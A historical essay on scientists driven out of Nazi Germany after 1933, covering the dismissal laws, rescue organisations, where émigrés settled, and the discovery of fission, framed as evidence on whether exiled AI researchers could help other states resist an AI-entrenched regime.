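# Émigré Scientists from Nazi Germany and the Shift of Capability to Their Host States

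## German science before 1933 and what the case is meant to show

After Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, his government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities and research institutes. Many left the country, and most of those settled in Britain or the United States, where some worked on radar, codebreaking and the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It is perhaps the best-known case of a state driving its own scientists to its rivals, and economists have used it to measure what scientists are worth to the places where they work. It also bears on the newer question of whether artificial intelligence researchers who fled a regime could help other states resist it.

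### Germany's standing in the 1920s

Germany entered the 1930s with the strongest record in science of any country. In *Hitler's Gift*, Medawar and Pyke (2012) count 100 Nobel Prizes in the sciences between 1901 and 1932, of which 33 went to Germans or people working in Germany, 18 to Britain and six to the United States. About a quarter of the German laureates were of Jewish descent, while Jews made up no more than 1 per cent of the population. Germany largely kept its lead after its defeat in the First World War. The Spectator (1950), a British weekly, credited German scientists with 13.5 of the 39 science prizes from 1918 to 1932, again about a third, compared with six for British scientists and 2.5 for Americans.

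Nobel Prizes are a rough measure, though. They often reward work done years earlier, and nominators favour their compatriots. The national totals in physics were also closer than the overall count suggests. Physics World's *Nobel population 1901-50* (2001) credits Britain with 13 physics prizes in that half-century, the United States with 12, Germany with 10 and France with seven. Schmidhuber's *Evolution of National Nobel Prize Shares in the 20th Century* (2010) instead counts each laureate's fraction of a shared prize and keeps a running total from 1901. Counted this way by citizenship, Germany led alone in physics from about 1908 until 1948, and led the sciences as a whole until 1964. Because a running total never drops old prizes, the late dates show how large Germany's early lead was but are little evidence about research in the 1950s. By country of birth, Germany keeps its lead in the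 sciences until the mid-1970s, a difference Schmidhuber attributes to emigration.

Chemistry had the closest ties to industry. German firms led the world in running research departments beside their factories, and the state universities liked to appoint scientists who had worked in industry. Medawar and Pyke give the example of Fritz Haber, who found a way to make ammonia, which could be converted into nitrates for explosives and fertiliser. Germany had imported its nitrates from Chile until the First World War cut off the supply, and Medawar and Pyke judge that without Haber's process it would almost certainly have lost within a year. The country that the refugees left had therefore already turned a laboratory result into industrial production on a scale that determined how long it could fight.

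The two great centres of German physics were Berlin and Göttingen. Berlin had Max Planck, whose quantum theory of 1900 held that energy comes in small fixed amounts, and Albert Einstein, whom Planck and the chemist Walther Nernst had recruited from Zurich. It also had institutes of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, a national research organisation founded in 1911. For a time in the 1920s, Planck, Nernst, Einstein and Max von Laue, all Nobel laureates, regularly sat in the front row of the weekly physics seminar. Munich was also important, chiefly because Arnold Sommerfeld taught there and trained nearly a third of Germany's physics professors.

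Göttingen was a small university town where well-to-do families took in scholars as paying guests. Its leading mathematician, David Hilbert, and his younger colleague Richard Courant pushed the mathematicians and physicists to work together. Max Born ran theoretical physics, while James Franck and Robert Pohl worked on the experimental side. In Göttingen in 1925, Born and two younger men, Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan, produced the first formulation of quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms (Schirrmacher, *Establishing Quantum Physics in Göttingen*). In mathematics Göttingen rivalled Berlin, and German was still the subject's leading language. But Germany had gaps in several newer branches of mathematics, partly because its mathematicians kept their distance from the strong school developing in Poland.

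Foreigners came to Germany to study physics. The University of Göttingen's *On the Shoulders of Giants*, a short history of its physics, lists the Englishman Patrick Blackett, who won a Nobel Prize in 1948, and the American Edward Condon among Franck's students. SNAC's *Franck, James, 1882-1964*, an archival guide to Franck's papers, adds another Englishman, Robert Atkinson, and three Americans, Francis Wheeler Loomis, Louis Turner and J. Gibson Winans. In 1927 Born had to plead with the ministry on behalf of Robert Oppenheimer, an American student who had not complied with the rules for doctoral candidates. Oppenheimer later directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

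This traffic complicates any simple story of gain and loss. British and American citizens had brought some German physics home before any refugees arrived. American universities were also already hiring in Europe. Princeton took on the Hungarians John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner in 1930, as the Nuclear Museum notes. The Spectator credited the American rise to three generations of enthusiasm for science. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024), an economic study of how dismissed academics got away, ranks Berlin and Göttingen among the world's best universities in many disciplines. It describes the refugees' arrival as "solidifying the transition of scientific leadership" to the United States, which suggests that the transition had already begun.

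### Who counts as an émigré scientist

An émigré scientist is a scientist or engineer who left Germany, or a country under its control or influence, because of Nazi persecution. The host state is the country that took the person in and where he or she then worked. Scientists count as émigrés regardless of their citizenship or birthplace, which matters most for the Hungarians.

*Berlin junction*, a study of Hungarian intellectual migration between 1919 and 1933, describes a "double migration". After the failed revolutions of 1918–19, anti-Semitism and a 1920 law that kept many Jews out of higher education drove gifted young Hungarians abroad, most often to German-speaking countries, whose language they already knew. When Hitler came to power they had to move again, usually to the United States. *Berlin junction* objects to grouping these people as "Germans". That is fair as biography, but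 in assessing what Germany lost, where scientists worked matters more than their nationality. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) traces 129 physicists from a list of displaced German scholars that a refugee organisation drew up in 1936. The list includes the Hungarians Eugene Wigner, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller and the Austrians Erwin Schrödinger and Lise Meitner, all of whom count towards Germany's loss.

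Von Neumann is a borderline case because he had a partial appointment at Princeton before 1933. He still counts as an émigré because he was due to lecture in Berlin that year and cancelled when the Nazis took power. Meitner stayed in Berlin until July 1938, when a Dutch colleague smuggled her into the Netherlands. Her host state was Sweden, which was not a great power.

Italian and Polish exiles are closely related cases, but they do not belong among the émigrés from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading Italian physicist, left Fascist Italy, collected his Nobel Prize in Stockholm in December 1938 and landed in New York on 2 January 1939, according to an older article in Physics Today. Becker and colleagues separate him from the German cases in a footnote, but their chart of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, compares the project's key scientists with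 and without "émigrés from Europe", a label that covers both Fermi and the refugees from Germany. Anyone who reads the chart as a measure of Germany's loss will therefore overstate it. The Polish codebreakers attacked German ciphers as employees of their own government and fled only when Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

### The technical ideas

Atoms of the same element can differ in mass. These variants, called isotopes, behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238; only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235.

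Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, the core of an atom, into two lighter ones. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. If these neutrons go on to split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions per generation is 2ⁿ after *n* generations, and about 80 generations are enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium. With fast neutrons, which have not been slowed down, this takes roughly a millionth of a second.

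In a small lump of metal, the chain reaction dies out because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because the volume where they arise grows with the cube of the radius, while the surface through which they leak grows only with the square. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction.

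Uranium-238 stops a fast chain reaction by absorbing or slowing too many of the neutrons. To make a uranium bomb, engineers must therefore separate out the rare isotope, uranium-235, and ordinary chemistry cannot do this. The two isotopes differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so the separation has to be repeated many times and takes a great deal of machinery.

Radar finds an object by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echo. The waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from something 150 kilometres away, since the pulse has to go there and back. The wider an antenna is relative to the wavelength, the narrower the beam it can form. A set small enough to fit in an aircraft therefore needs short waves, of around ten centimetres, to form a narrow beam, and early transmitters were too weak at such wavelengths.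 The cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that physicists at the University of Birmingham developed in 1940, made powerful radar at these wavelengths possible.

A rotor cipher machine scrambles a message letter by letter. In Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used, each key press sent a current through a row of wired wheels called rotors and lit up a substitute letter. Each press also moved a rotor one step, so the same letter typed twice would normally come out differently. Three rotors with 26 positions each allow 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. Operators could also change the order of the rotors and the cables on a plugboard, which greatly multiplied the possibilities. A codebreaker first had to work out the internal wiring, which was a problem for a mathematician. Finding the current settings, which changed regularly, then required staff and machines working quickly.

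### Knowledge and capability

In each of these fields, a state's scientists may understand the principle behind a device that the state cannot build or use. Capability refers only to what the state can build and use.

The physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from German-occupied Denmark the previous autumn, wrote to the British prime minister on 22 May 1944 (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*). He wrote that the principles of releasing nuclear energy had been visible in outline before the war and were "common knowledge to physicists all over the world", but that nobody could be sure "whether the task would surpass human resources". Bohr had been among the doubters. In a 1996 interview, *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, Teller recalled Bohr telling a group of refugee physicists that they could not get enough uranium-235 for a bomb unless they wanted to "turn the whole country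 into a factory". Teller was speaking more than fifty years later, but the letter supports the substance of his memory.

Scientific knowledge could move between countries far more easily than a separation plant could. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr brought the news of fission to New York by ship on 16 January 1939, and ten days later he and Fermi explained it to a conference in Washington.

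The support a host state gives an idea can be called host resources. The first is money, including money for approaches that fail. The idea also needs factories, heavy equipment, materials such as uranium ore, and industrial labour. Bohr described the American physicists as working hand in hand with "a whole army of engineers and technicians". Official permission is also necessary, though easier to overlook. Once war broke out, a refugee from Germany living in Britain or the United States became an enemy alien, meaning a citizen of a hostile country, and officials could bar such a person from secret work however useful he or she might be. Lastly, the host must have a motive. A government that feels no threat has little reason to divert steel, electricity and engineers from other uses to something that may not work.

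One remark in Bohr's letter blurs the distinction. He told Churchill that the enterprise, though immense, had demanded "a much smaller effort than might have been anticipated", because those working on it kept finding easier ways to produce the materials. Bohr thought this was important for the prospect of other states competing, but it also matters for judging the émigrés. A good idea can reduce the size of the factory a state needs, which makes it hard to divide the credit cleanly between the person who had the idea and the government that paid for the factory.

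### The claim under test

The claim is that exiled scientists changed the balance of power in the 1940s because rich host states put vast resources behind them, and that such hosts may not exist after AI entrenchment, in which a ruler or regime uses AI to make its hold on power very hard to reverse. The worst case for exiles is a regime so far ahead in AI that no other state has comparable resources. The modern counterpart of the uranium separation plant would be compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

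The historical half of the claim could be wrong in several ways. Britain and the United States might have developed the same weapons and methods nearly as soon with their own scientists, many of whom had studied in Germany. The fact that the bomb came after the refugees does not prove that it came because of them. The émigrés' ideas might have been cheap to put to use, in which case the hosts' wealth mattered less than claimed. Or the new weapons and methods might have changed the course of the war less than their fame suggests.

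The half about AI depends on a similarity between two very different technologies. It requires that AI researchers, like the physicists of 1933, carry valuable knowledge out of the country in their heads, and that this knowledge is of little use without large amounts of compute. It also requires judging whether any state outside the regime would still have the means to use what the exiles knew and be willing to let them try.

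## Dismissal in Germany and reception abroad, 1933–1939

### The Civil Service Law

German universities were state institutions and their professors were civil servants, so the new government could remove them by changing the rules of public employment. It did this on 7 April 1933 with the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which allowed the removal of officials "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law" (English text in *German History in Documents and Images*). Section 3 ordered civil servants "of non-Aryan descent" into retirement. Section 4 allowed the dismissal of anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty to the state. There was no appeal, and the authorities had to notify everyone affected by the end of September. Officials with less than ten years' service received no pension, which left many younger scientists without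 an income.

Four days later, the government defined a "non-Aryan" as anyone with at least one Jewish parent or grandparent, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*. Baptised Christians with such ancestry therefore lost their posts too.

Section 3 exempted officials who had been in service since 1 August 1914, men who had fought at the front in the First World War, and anyone who had lost a father or son in it. Becker and colleagues found that the authorities applied these terms strictly. A veteran had to have come under enemy fire, and doctors who had served in field hospitals did not qualify. Few Jewish professors had been in service since 1914, so most of those who kept their posts were former combatants. James Franck, the Göttingen experimentalist, could have stayed but resigned in protest on 17 April. Despite the exemptions,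 77 per cent of the Jewish academics whom Becker and colleagues traced lost their posts in 1933 or 1934. That figure excludes people who, like Franck, resigned before being dismissed.

The protection ended in 1935. The Reich Citizenship Law of that September, one of the Nuremberg Laws, reserved citizenship for people "of German or kindred blood". A regulation of 14 November, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Reich Citizenship Law of September 15, 1935*, barred Jews from public office and retired the remaining Jewish civil servants on 31 December. Front-line veterans kept a full pension until they reached the age limit. The regulation defined a Jew more narrowly than the 1933 rules had, as someone with three Jewish grandparents, or with two and some further tie, such as a Jewish spouse. Because of this, a few academics with no more than two Jewish grandparents survived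 the war in Germany. But by 1939 virtually all Jewish academics had lost their posts.

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and repeated the dismissals there within months. A decree in May was the Austrian counterpart of the 1933 law, but the dismissals had already begun. Reiter's *Finis Austriae* (2021) describes a ministry list of 22 April that ordered the immediate dismissal of at least 65 members of the Vienna faculty that included the physicists, chemists and mathematicians. The University of Vienna's *Expulsion of teachers and students in 1938* records that the university drove out about 350 teachers, more than 200 of them on racial grounds and 130 on political ones. It also expelled 2,230 students as Jews. Erwin Schrödinger had left Berlin for Britain and then accepted a post in Austria. After the annexation he wrote what Physics Today calls a "fawning letter to Hitler" before having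 to flee a second time.

Sources disagree on how many Viennese scientists in each subject lost their posts. Reiter says that 50 per cent of the physicists, 43 per cent of the chemists and 32 per cent of the mathematicians did. Jewish News' *The Expulsion of the Intellectuals* reports nine of 28 physicists (32 per cent), ten of 20 chemists (50 per cent) and five of 14 mathematicians (36 per cent). Both sources include 50 and 32 per cent but for different subjects, so somebody has probably mixed up the labels. On either account, each subject lost between about a third and a half of its staff. Reiter's figures for Vienna's Radium Institute give a better idea of the quality of the scientists lost. The institute lost about a quarter of its staff in 1938, but those people had written half of its publications since 1910.

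### How much of German science left its posts

The economist Fabian Waldinger found the same imbalance across Germany. His *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings, for which he had to establish how productive the dismissed scientists had been before 1933. The table gives his figures as quoted in a Progress Forum essay of the same title.

| Subject | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
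|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

Based on each group's share of citations and of scientists, the average dismissed physicist had drawn about ten times as many citations as the average physicist who kept his post. In mathematics the ratio was about seven to one, and in chemistry less than two to one. The dismissed physicists' share of papers was far smaller than their share of citations, so much of the difference came from how often others cited each paper. A few very famous scientists can raise an average like this, and citations to old papers don't measure what someone will do next.

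The chemistry figures matter for capability because of the subject's close ties to industry. The chemists who stayed had earned more than three quarters of the citations. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) puts the loss somewhat higher, at 93 of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, or 17.4 per cent, but its count includes Austria and runs to 1941. So the Nazi government removed much of the country's best theoretical and mathematical talent but left most of its academic chemistry in place.

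### Who got out

Scientists who lost their posts did not always leave Germany. The state did not formally ban emigration in the 1930s, but it used a "Reich Flight Tax" to confiscate the property of Jews who left or seemed about to leave. From October 1941 it barred Jews from leaving.

Becker and colleagues compiled a census of dismissed academics, starting from the List of Displaced German Scholars, the refugee organisation's 1936 directory, and checking it against 60 studies of individual universities and 16 of individual subjects. They then traced each person year by year through shipping lists, naturalisation records, obituaries and publications. They found 1,370 academics with at least one Jewish grandparent, in every discipline from physics to law, and established where 1,327 of them were on the key dates. The census is not quite a count of émigré scientists, because it omits people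 who lost their posts only for their politics or because of a Jewish spouse.

By January 1939, 74 per cent of the academics had emigrated, and by January 1945, 81 per cent. For German Jews as a whole, the figures were 31 and 51 per cent. The Nazis murdered about 6 per cent of the academics, a figure that includes people who killed themselves to avoid deportation. Some came very close to escaping. Robert Liefmann, an economist at Freiburg, had a post waiting at New York University when he died in an internment camp in southern France.

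Becker and colleagues studied why some Jewish academics got out and others did not, and in particular whether having former colleagues already abroad helped. They defined a person's network as all the Jewish academics who had worked in the same subject and city at any time between January 1929 and January 1933. Fixing the network before Hitler took power excludes friendships that people formed in order to escape. They then counted the members of each network who had emigrated by January 1935, whom they called early émigrés.

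A simple comparison would still mislead, because a physicist in a large, famous department had more such colleagues and might have found a job abroad anyway. The study therefore first compares people with the same employment history by city and subject, so that the remaining differences come from ordinary staff turnover. For example, the mathematician Stefan Cohn-Vossen moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and emigrated early. Mathematicians who had arrived in Göttingen before he left had one more useful contact than those who arrived afterwards.

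The second step uses the exemptions in the 1933 law. Whether a colleague had served at the front or behind the lines affected how soon he lost his post, and people who lost their posts early were much more likely to emigrate early. A colleague's war service had no obvious connection with anyone else's talent or wish to leave. Becker and co-authors therefore used the number of colleagues dismissed in 1933 and 1934 as an instrumental variable. They used it to predict the number of early émigrés in each person's network, then estimated the effect from the predicted numbers alone.

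Ten more ties to early émigrés raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5.0 percentage points, and the effect on emigration by 1945 was the same. The average academic had 11 such ties. As a check, the study assigned academics to false subjects, such as art history for a physicist, but kept their moves between cities. None of 1,000 networks created this way produced an effect as large as that of the real network.

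An effect of five percentage points is modest given that three quarters of the group got out. But half had already left by January 1935, too early for contacts abroad to make much difference. Of the 634 still in Germany then, fewer than half escaped by 1939, and ten more ties raised the chance of escape by almost 14 percentage points. Becker and colleagues give this estimate less weight because staying until 1935 was partly a choice.

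Ten contacts raised an academic's chance of emigrating by 3.5 percentage points in the natural sciences and medicine, compared with 14.8 points in the humanities and social sciences. Becker and colleagues explain the difference by how easily foreigners could judge the work. American science students had to read German and foreign libraries took the German journals, so a physicist's record was already known abroad, while a historian who wrote books in German needed someone to vouch for him. Academics in the top tenth of their subject by reputation were also 11.5 percentage points more likely to emigrate by 1939 than those in the bottom half.

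Richard Courant, the Göttingen mathematician, is the study's main example of a useful contact. After the authorities put him on leave in 1933, he spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He had trouble securing a permanent post himself, but he received dozens of letters asking for help. Becker and colleagues found documents showing that he helped at least eight mathematicians. He got Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge, helped him to a permanent job at the University of Kentucky and later brought him to New York. He also wrote to everyone he knew in applied mathematics about Kurt Friedrichs, who was not Jewish but had a Jewish wife.

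Two academics who had worked together in Germany had a 5 per cent chance of working in the same foreign city and subject at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3 per cent for two who had not. This is only a correlation, because the dismissals predict who left early but not where they went. But if early arrivals did draw others after them, a country that admitted a few people in 1933 was likely to receive more later.

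### Where they went

The table lists the main countries where Becker and colleagues located the academics on 1 January 1945. People who had died by then appear under the country where they died.

| Country | Academics | Share of the 1,327 traced |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 473 | 35.6% |
| Britain | 246 | 18.5% |
| Palestine (now Israel) | 67 | 5.0% |
| Switzerland | 46 | 3.5% |
| Turkey | 36 | 2.7% |
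| Sweden | 27 | 2.0% |
| Netherlands | 18 | 1.4% |
| France | 17 | 1.3% |
| Brazil | 16 | 1.2% |
| Australia | 11 | 0.8% |
| Canada | 8 | 0.6% |
| Soviet Union | 6 | 0.5% |

Two thirds of those who got out of Germany were in the United States or Britain. The American lead took time to develop. Of 126 displaced physicists traced in Physics Today, 36 made their first permanent move abroad to Britain and 30 to the United States. Britain was closer, and many émigrés who ended up in America, including Courant and Leo Szilard, had stopped in Britain first. Among dismissed chemists, 26 worked in each country, according to Moser and colleagues.

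Moser and colleagues argue that the United States at first received a weaker group of émigré chemists, because Oxford and Cambridge were quick to offer places to the most prominent. The chemists who went to America were also younger, averaging 45 in 1933, compared with 49 for the others.

### The rescue bodies

Few universities could hire the refugees without outside funding, because the Depression had led to cuts in staff and pay. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist who became a professor at Birmingham in 1937, recalled that British posts opened up almost only when someone resigned, retired or died.

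In the spring of 1933 William Beveridge and Lionel Robbins, two economists from the London School of Economics, read the first list of dismissals while on holiday in Vienna and went home to raise money. Their fund led to a national body, the Academic Assistance Council, which was announced on 22 May with 41 signatures and the physicist Ernest Rutherford as its head. Brinson (2006), in *Science in Exile*, describes the council as a kind of employment exchange that paid people while they looked for work. Its grants of £250 a year for a married scholar and £182 for a single one covered only bare subsistence. After a year the council reported that 178 scholars had found places in Britain, mostly temporary, including 31 at Cambridge.

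The council had little money. It received £13,223 in its first year and gave maintenance grants to 49 people, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. At the married rate, this would have supported about 53 people for a year, while the council knew of 1,202 who had lost their posts. Between 1933 and 1939 the council and its successor, the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning, raised £100,000, according to Cara, the charity that continues their work. That would have paid for about 400 annual grants at that rate. The society helped many more people than it could pay, mainly by finding them jobs.

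In the United States, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German (later Foreign) Scholars gave money to universities, which appointed the refugees. It supported 335 scholars over twelve years, according to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*, although the Botstiber Institute's *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis* gives 288. The largest single donor was the Rockefeller Foundation, which already financed research on both sides of the Atlantic. By the end of 1936 it had granted $532,181 for 151 scholars in eleven countries, or about $3,500 each, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation*. Earlier, it had provided $340,000 of the roughly $1,000,000 that academic committees in all countries raised over two years, according to the agency's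 *Reveal Exiles Assisted by Rockefeller*. In 1940 the foundation allocated funds for another hundred scholars, many of them by then in danger outside Germany.

These sums were trivial compared with the cost of any weapon, and many people still went without help. Of 1,639 scholars, Jewish and non-Jewish, who had lost positions by the end of 1936, 835 had found a place abroad, and 432 of those places seemed permanent. About 6,000 people applied to the Emergency Committee over its lifetime, and it supported roughly one in eighteen.

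Rescuers favoured eminent scholars, and governments encouraged them to. On 12 April 1933 the British cabinet discussed securing for the country "prominent Jews who were being expelled from Germany" and had achieved distinction in science, medicine, industry or the arts, but insisted that they cost the taxpayer nothing. In America the Emergency Committee preferred established scholars, partly so that refugees would not compete with young Americans for scarce junior posts. American immigration law had a similar effect because it admitted professors outside the national quotas only if they had been teaching during the previous two years. A lecturer dismissed in 1933 might no longer qualify by 1936. Many younger people in the 1936 directory of displaced scholars are marked "Unpl", for unplaced.

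The case of Gertrud Kornfeld, a physical chemist from Berlin, shows how the refusals worked. The physicists at Imperial College in London wanted to give her laboratory space. Henry Tizard, the head of the college, agreed to waive her fee for a year but thought it would be a mistake for the college to apply to renew her grant. A year later he wrote to the physiologist A. V. Hill that many of his governors thought they had "done quite enough for displaced scientists already". Brinson notes in Tizard's defence that laboratory scientists cost a college far more in facilities than arts scholars did. Kornfeld found no position in England. She went to Vienna on a fellowship from an American association of university women, then to the United States, where she worked for Kodak.

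Prejudice also kept émigrés out of some positions. Moser and colleagues cite historical accounts that American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists, and that the chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

Private companies could be more generous when they expected to benefit. Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company, funded a group of eminent refugees, most of them at Oxford. Frederick Lindemann, who had studied in Berlin and ran Oxford's Clarendon Laboratory, travelled to Germany to look for physicists who had lost their posts. He brought back Franz Simon, Nicholas Kurti, Heinrich Kuhn and Kurt Mendelssohn, and Brinson credits him with transforming Oxford physics.

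Émigré scientists could find a place in a laboratory and still lack support for their ideas. In 1934, four years before the discovery of fission, Szilard was looking for a place in London to study whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. G. P. Thomson at Imperial College showed little interest and wanted any results published, while Szilard wanted to keep them from Germany. Patrick Blackett, who had helped many refugees, reportedly told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England", but that in Russia a physicist who asked for a chain reaction would get all the money and facilities he needed.

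### Turkey and other small hosts

Istanbul University employed 51 of the academics in the census at some point between 1934 and 1945. Only Cambridge, with 57, had more; Oxford had 44 and Harvard 21. Istanbul could hire so many because Kemal Atatürk's government closed the city's old university in the summer of 1933 and founded a new one on Western lines, just as German professors were losing their jobs. Philipp Schwartz, a refugee pathologist who had started an organisation in Zurich to find work for his colleagues, went to Ankara in July and negotiated some thirty salaried professorships, at a time when Britain was offering subsistence grants. By the spring of 1934 Turkey had taken 33 displaced scholars and the United States 58.

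The Turkish government wanted teachers who would write textbooks and lecture in Turkish within a few years. Until then, the newcomers worked through interpreters. The government got a modern university, but Turkey lacked an electronics industry and a large research budget, which affected some scientists more than others.

Arthur von Hippel was a Göttingen physicist who studied how insulating materials break down under high voltage. He was not Jewish, but his marriage to James Franck's daughter put him at risk under the racial rules. He went to Istanbul in 1933, stayed briefly, and then worked at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. In 1936 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he built up the Laboratory for Insulation Research.

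Von Hippel's subject turned out to be essential for radar. An insulator in a rapidly alternating electric field absorbs some of the field's energy and turns it into heat. The amount depends on the material and the frequency, so a plastic that worked well in an ordinary radio cable could absorb much of a radar pulse at a wavelength of ten centimetres. Engineers needed reliable values for every material the waves passed through, including those in cables, seals and antenna covers. During the war his laboratory measured many materials across the frequencies in use and issued the results as tables for designers. It also investigated barium titanate, a ceramic that can store far more charge than ordinary insulators and allows much smaller capacitors, the components that hold charge in a circuit.

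Von Hippel could have understood all of this in Istanbul, but he needed microwave sources to do the measurements. For the results to matter, he also needed manufacturers to supply samples and a radar programme to use the tables. MIT had the main American radar laboratory on its campus.

William Prager, a specialist in mechanics who had worked at Göttingen, lost a new chair at Karlsruhe in 1933. He taught in Istanbul until 1941, wrote textbooks in Turkish and continued to publish research, which in his field required little more than paper and a library. He then moved to Brown University in Rhode Island to direct a wartime programme in applied mechanics that grew into the university's Division of Applied Mathematics. In 1943 he founded the *Quarterly of Applied Mathematics*. He had done good work in Turkey, but at Brown he gained a supply of advanced students and colleagues, and American industry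 and armed forces that wanted to hire them.

The careers of von Hippel and Prager are weak evidence about hosts in general, because both men are well known for what they did after they left Turkey, and American universities picked people they expected to succeed. At least 15 of the 51 émigrés in Istanbul had left Turkey by 1945. If these were the ablest, a simple comparison of Turkish and American émigrés would exaggerate the effect of the host. Comparing von Hippel's work in Istanbul with his work in Massachusetts avoids this problem, because his ability was the same in both places. But the war confounds that comparison, since it had started by the time his American work produced results. A Turkish government at war might also have found uses for him, though it could hardly have built an electronics industry in time.

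Other small hosts benefited from scientists whose work was inexpensive to support. Gerhard Herzberg went to the University of Saskatchewan in Canada and later won the 1971 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for research on the spectra of free radicals, short-lived fragments of molecules. Ernst Alexander and Günther Wolfsohn helped start experimental physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. A modest laboratory could support excellent science, but neither place could turn it into weapons on its own.

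### The Soviet Union

Blackett's remark to Szilard made some sense in 1934, when the Soviet state was spending heavily on science and welcomed foreign specialists. Some émigrés went there because they were communists or because nobody else had offered them a job. But they could not rely on being allowed to work, or even to live. In the Great Purge of 1937–38, the secret police arrested hundreds of thousands of people and treated a German passport as sufficient grounds to suspect espionage.

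Fritz Noether, an applied mathematician and brother of the algebraist Emmy Noether, had been wounded in the First World War and should have kept his chair at Breslau under the exemption for veterans. Hostility there forced him out anyway, and in 1934 he took a professorship at Tomsk in Siberia. The police arrested him in November 1937, and a court sentenced him to 25 years for spying and sabotage. In September 1941, as the German army advanced, his jailers shot him at Orel. The Soviet Supreme Court declared him innocent in 1988. The Soviet authorities also executed Hans Hellmann, a pioneer of quantum chemistry, four years after he fled Germany, according to Physics Today. Since Becker and colleagues count people where they died, some of the six academics they place in the Soviet Union in 1945 may already have been dead.

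The émigrés who went to the Soviet Union were not a representative sample either, since they were few and some had gone for political reasons. But differences in ability cannot explain what happened to them, because the police did not choose their targets by scientific merit. The Soviet Union was also far better equipped than Turkey to use a good physicist. It had factories, raw materials and serious research institutes, and within a few years it would have a strong military motive.

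Fritz Houtermans, a communist of partly Jewish descent, left Germany for England in 1933. He had taken his doctorate under Franck at Göttingen, and in 1929 he and Robert Atkinson, one of Franck's English students, had proposed that stars get their heat by building heavier nuclei from light ones. In England he worked in the laboratories of the electronics company EMI. In 1935 he moved to the Ukrainian Physico-Technical Institute in Kharkov, one of the best in the Soviet Union. The Soviet police arrested him in December 1937, held him for more than two years, and handed him over to the Gestapo in the spring of 1940, while Stalin and Hitler were partners. The physicist Max von Laue helped to get him released and into a private laboratory in Berlin, where he was working on nuclear chain reactions by 1941.

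## From the discovery of fission to a government decision, 1938–1941

### How Meitner and Frisch explained fission

In December 1938, five months after her escape from Berlin, Lise Meitner received a letter in Sweden from her former colleague Otto Hahn. Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, both chemists, had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element with little more than half of uranium's mass. They could not explain the result, and Meitner worked on it over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch, an Austrian physicist who had also lost his position in Germany.

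Meitner and Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. The electric charges in a uranium nucleus repel one another so strongly that they almost cancel the forces holding the drop together, so one extra neutron can make it wobble, stretch and divide. The two pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy. They estimated this energy at about 200 million electronvolts per nucleus, tens of millions of times what an atom releases when it burns. Frisch soon set up the first experiment designed to show the effect.

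Frisch could do this partly because of the rescue bodies. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, records that a grant from the Academic Assistance Council funded a year in London for him after 1933. When the money ran out, Patrick Blackett persuaded Niels Bohr to take him on in Copenhagen. But Hahn had made the discovery in Berlin, and within weeks physicists everywhere could read both the finding and the explanation, so exile gave the Allies no monopoly on it.

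### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, who had been looking for a chain reaction since 1934, now needed to know whether fission released new neutrons. At the start of 1939 he had, in the historian Spencer Weart's words, "neither a job nor a home". According to Szilard's recollections in UC San Diego Library's *America 1938 through November 1940*, he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium and got permission to work at Columbia University in New York for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn found about two new neutrons for each one the uranium absorbed.

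Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris made the same discovery at about the same time, so Szilard did little to hasten it. He stood out for his alarm about what it might lead to. Fermi, the Italian exile, put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and thought it prudent to play the matter down. Szilard thought it safer to assume that one would happen and to keep the results from Germany, but Joliot published his. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the American physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945, credits the early efforts at secrecy and at winning government support largely to Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, Victor Weisskopf and Fermi. Smyth thought American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly saw what needed doing.

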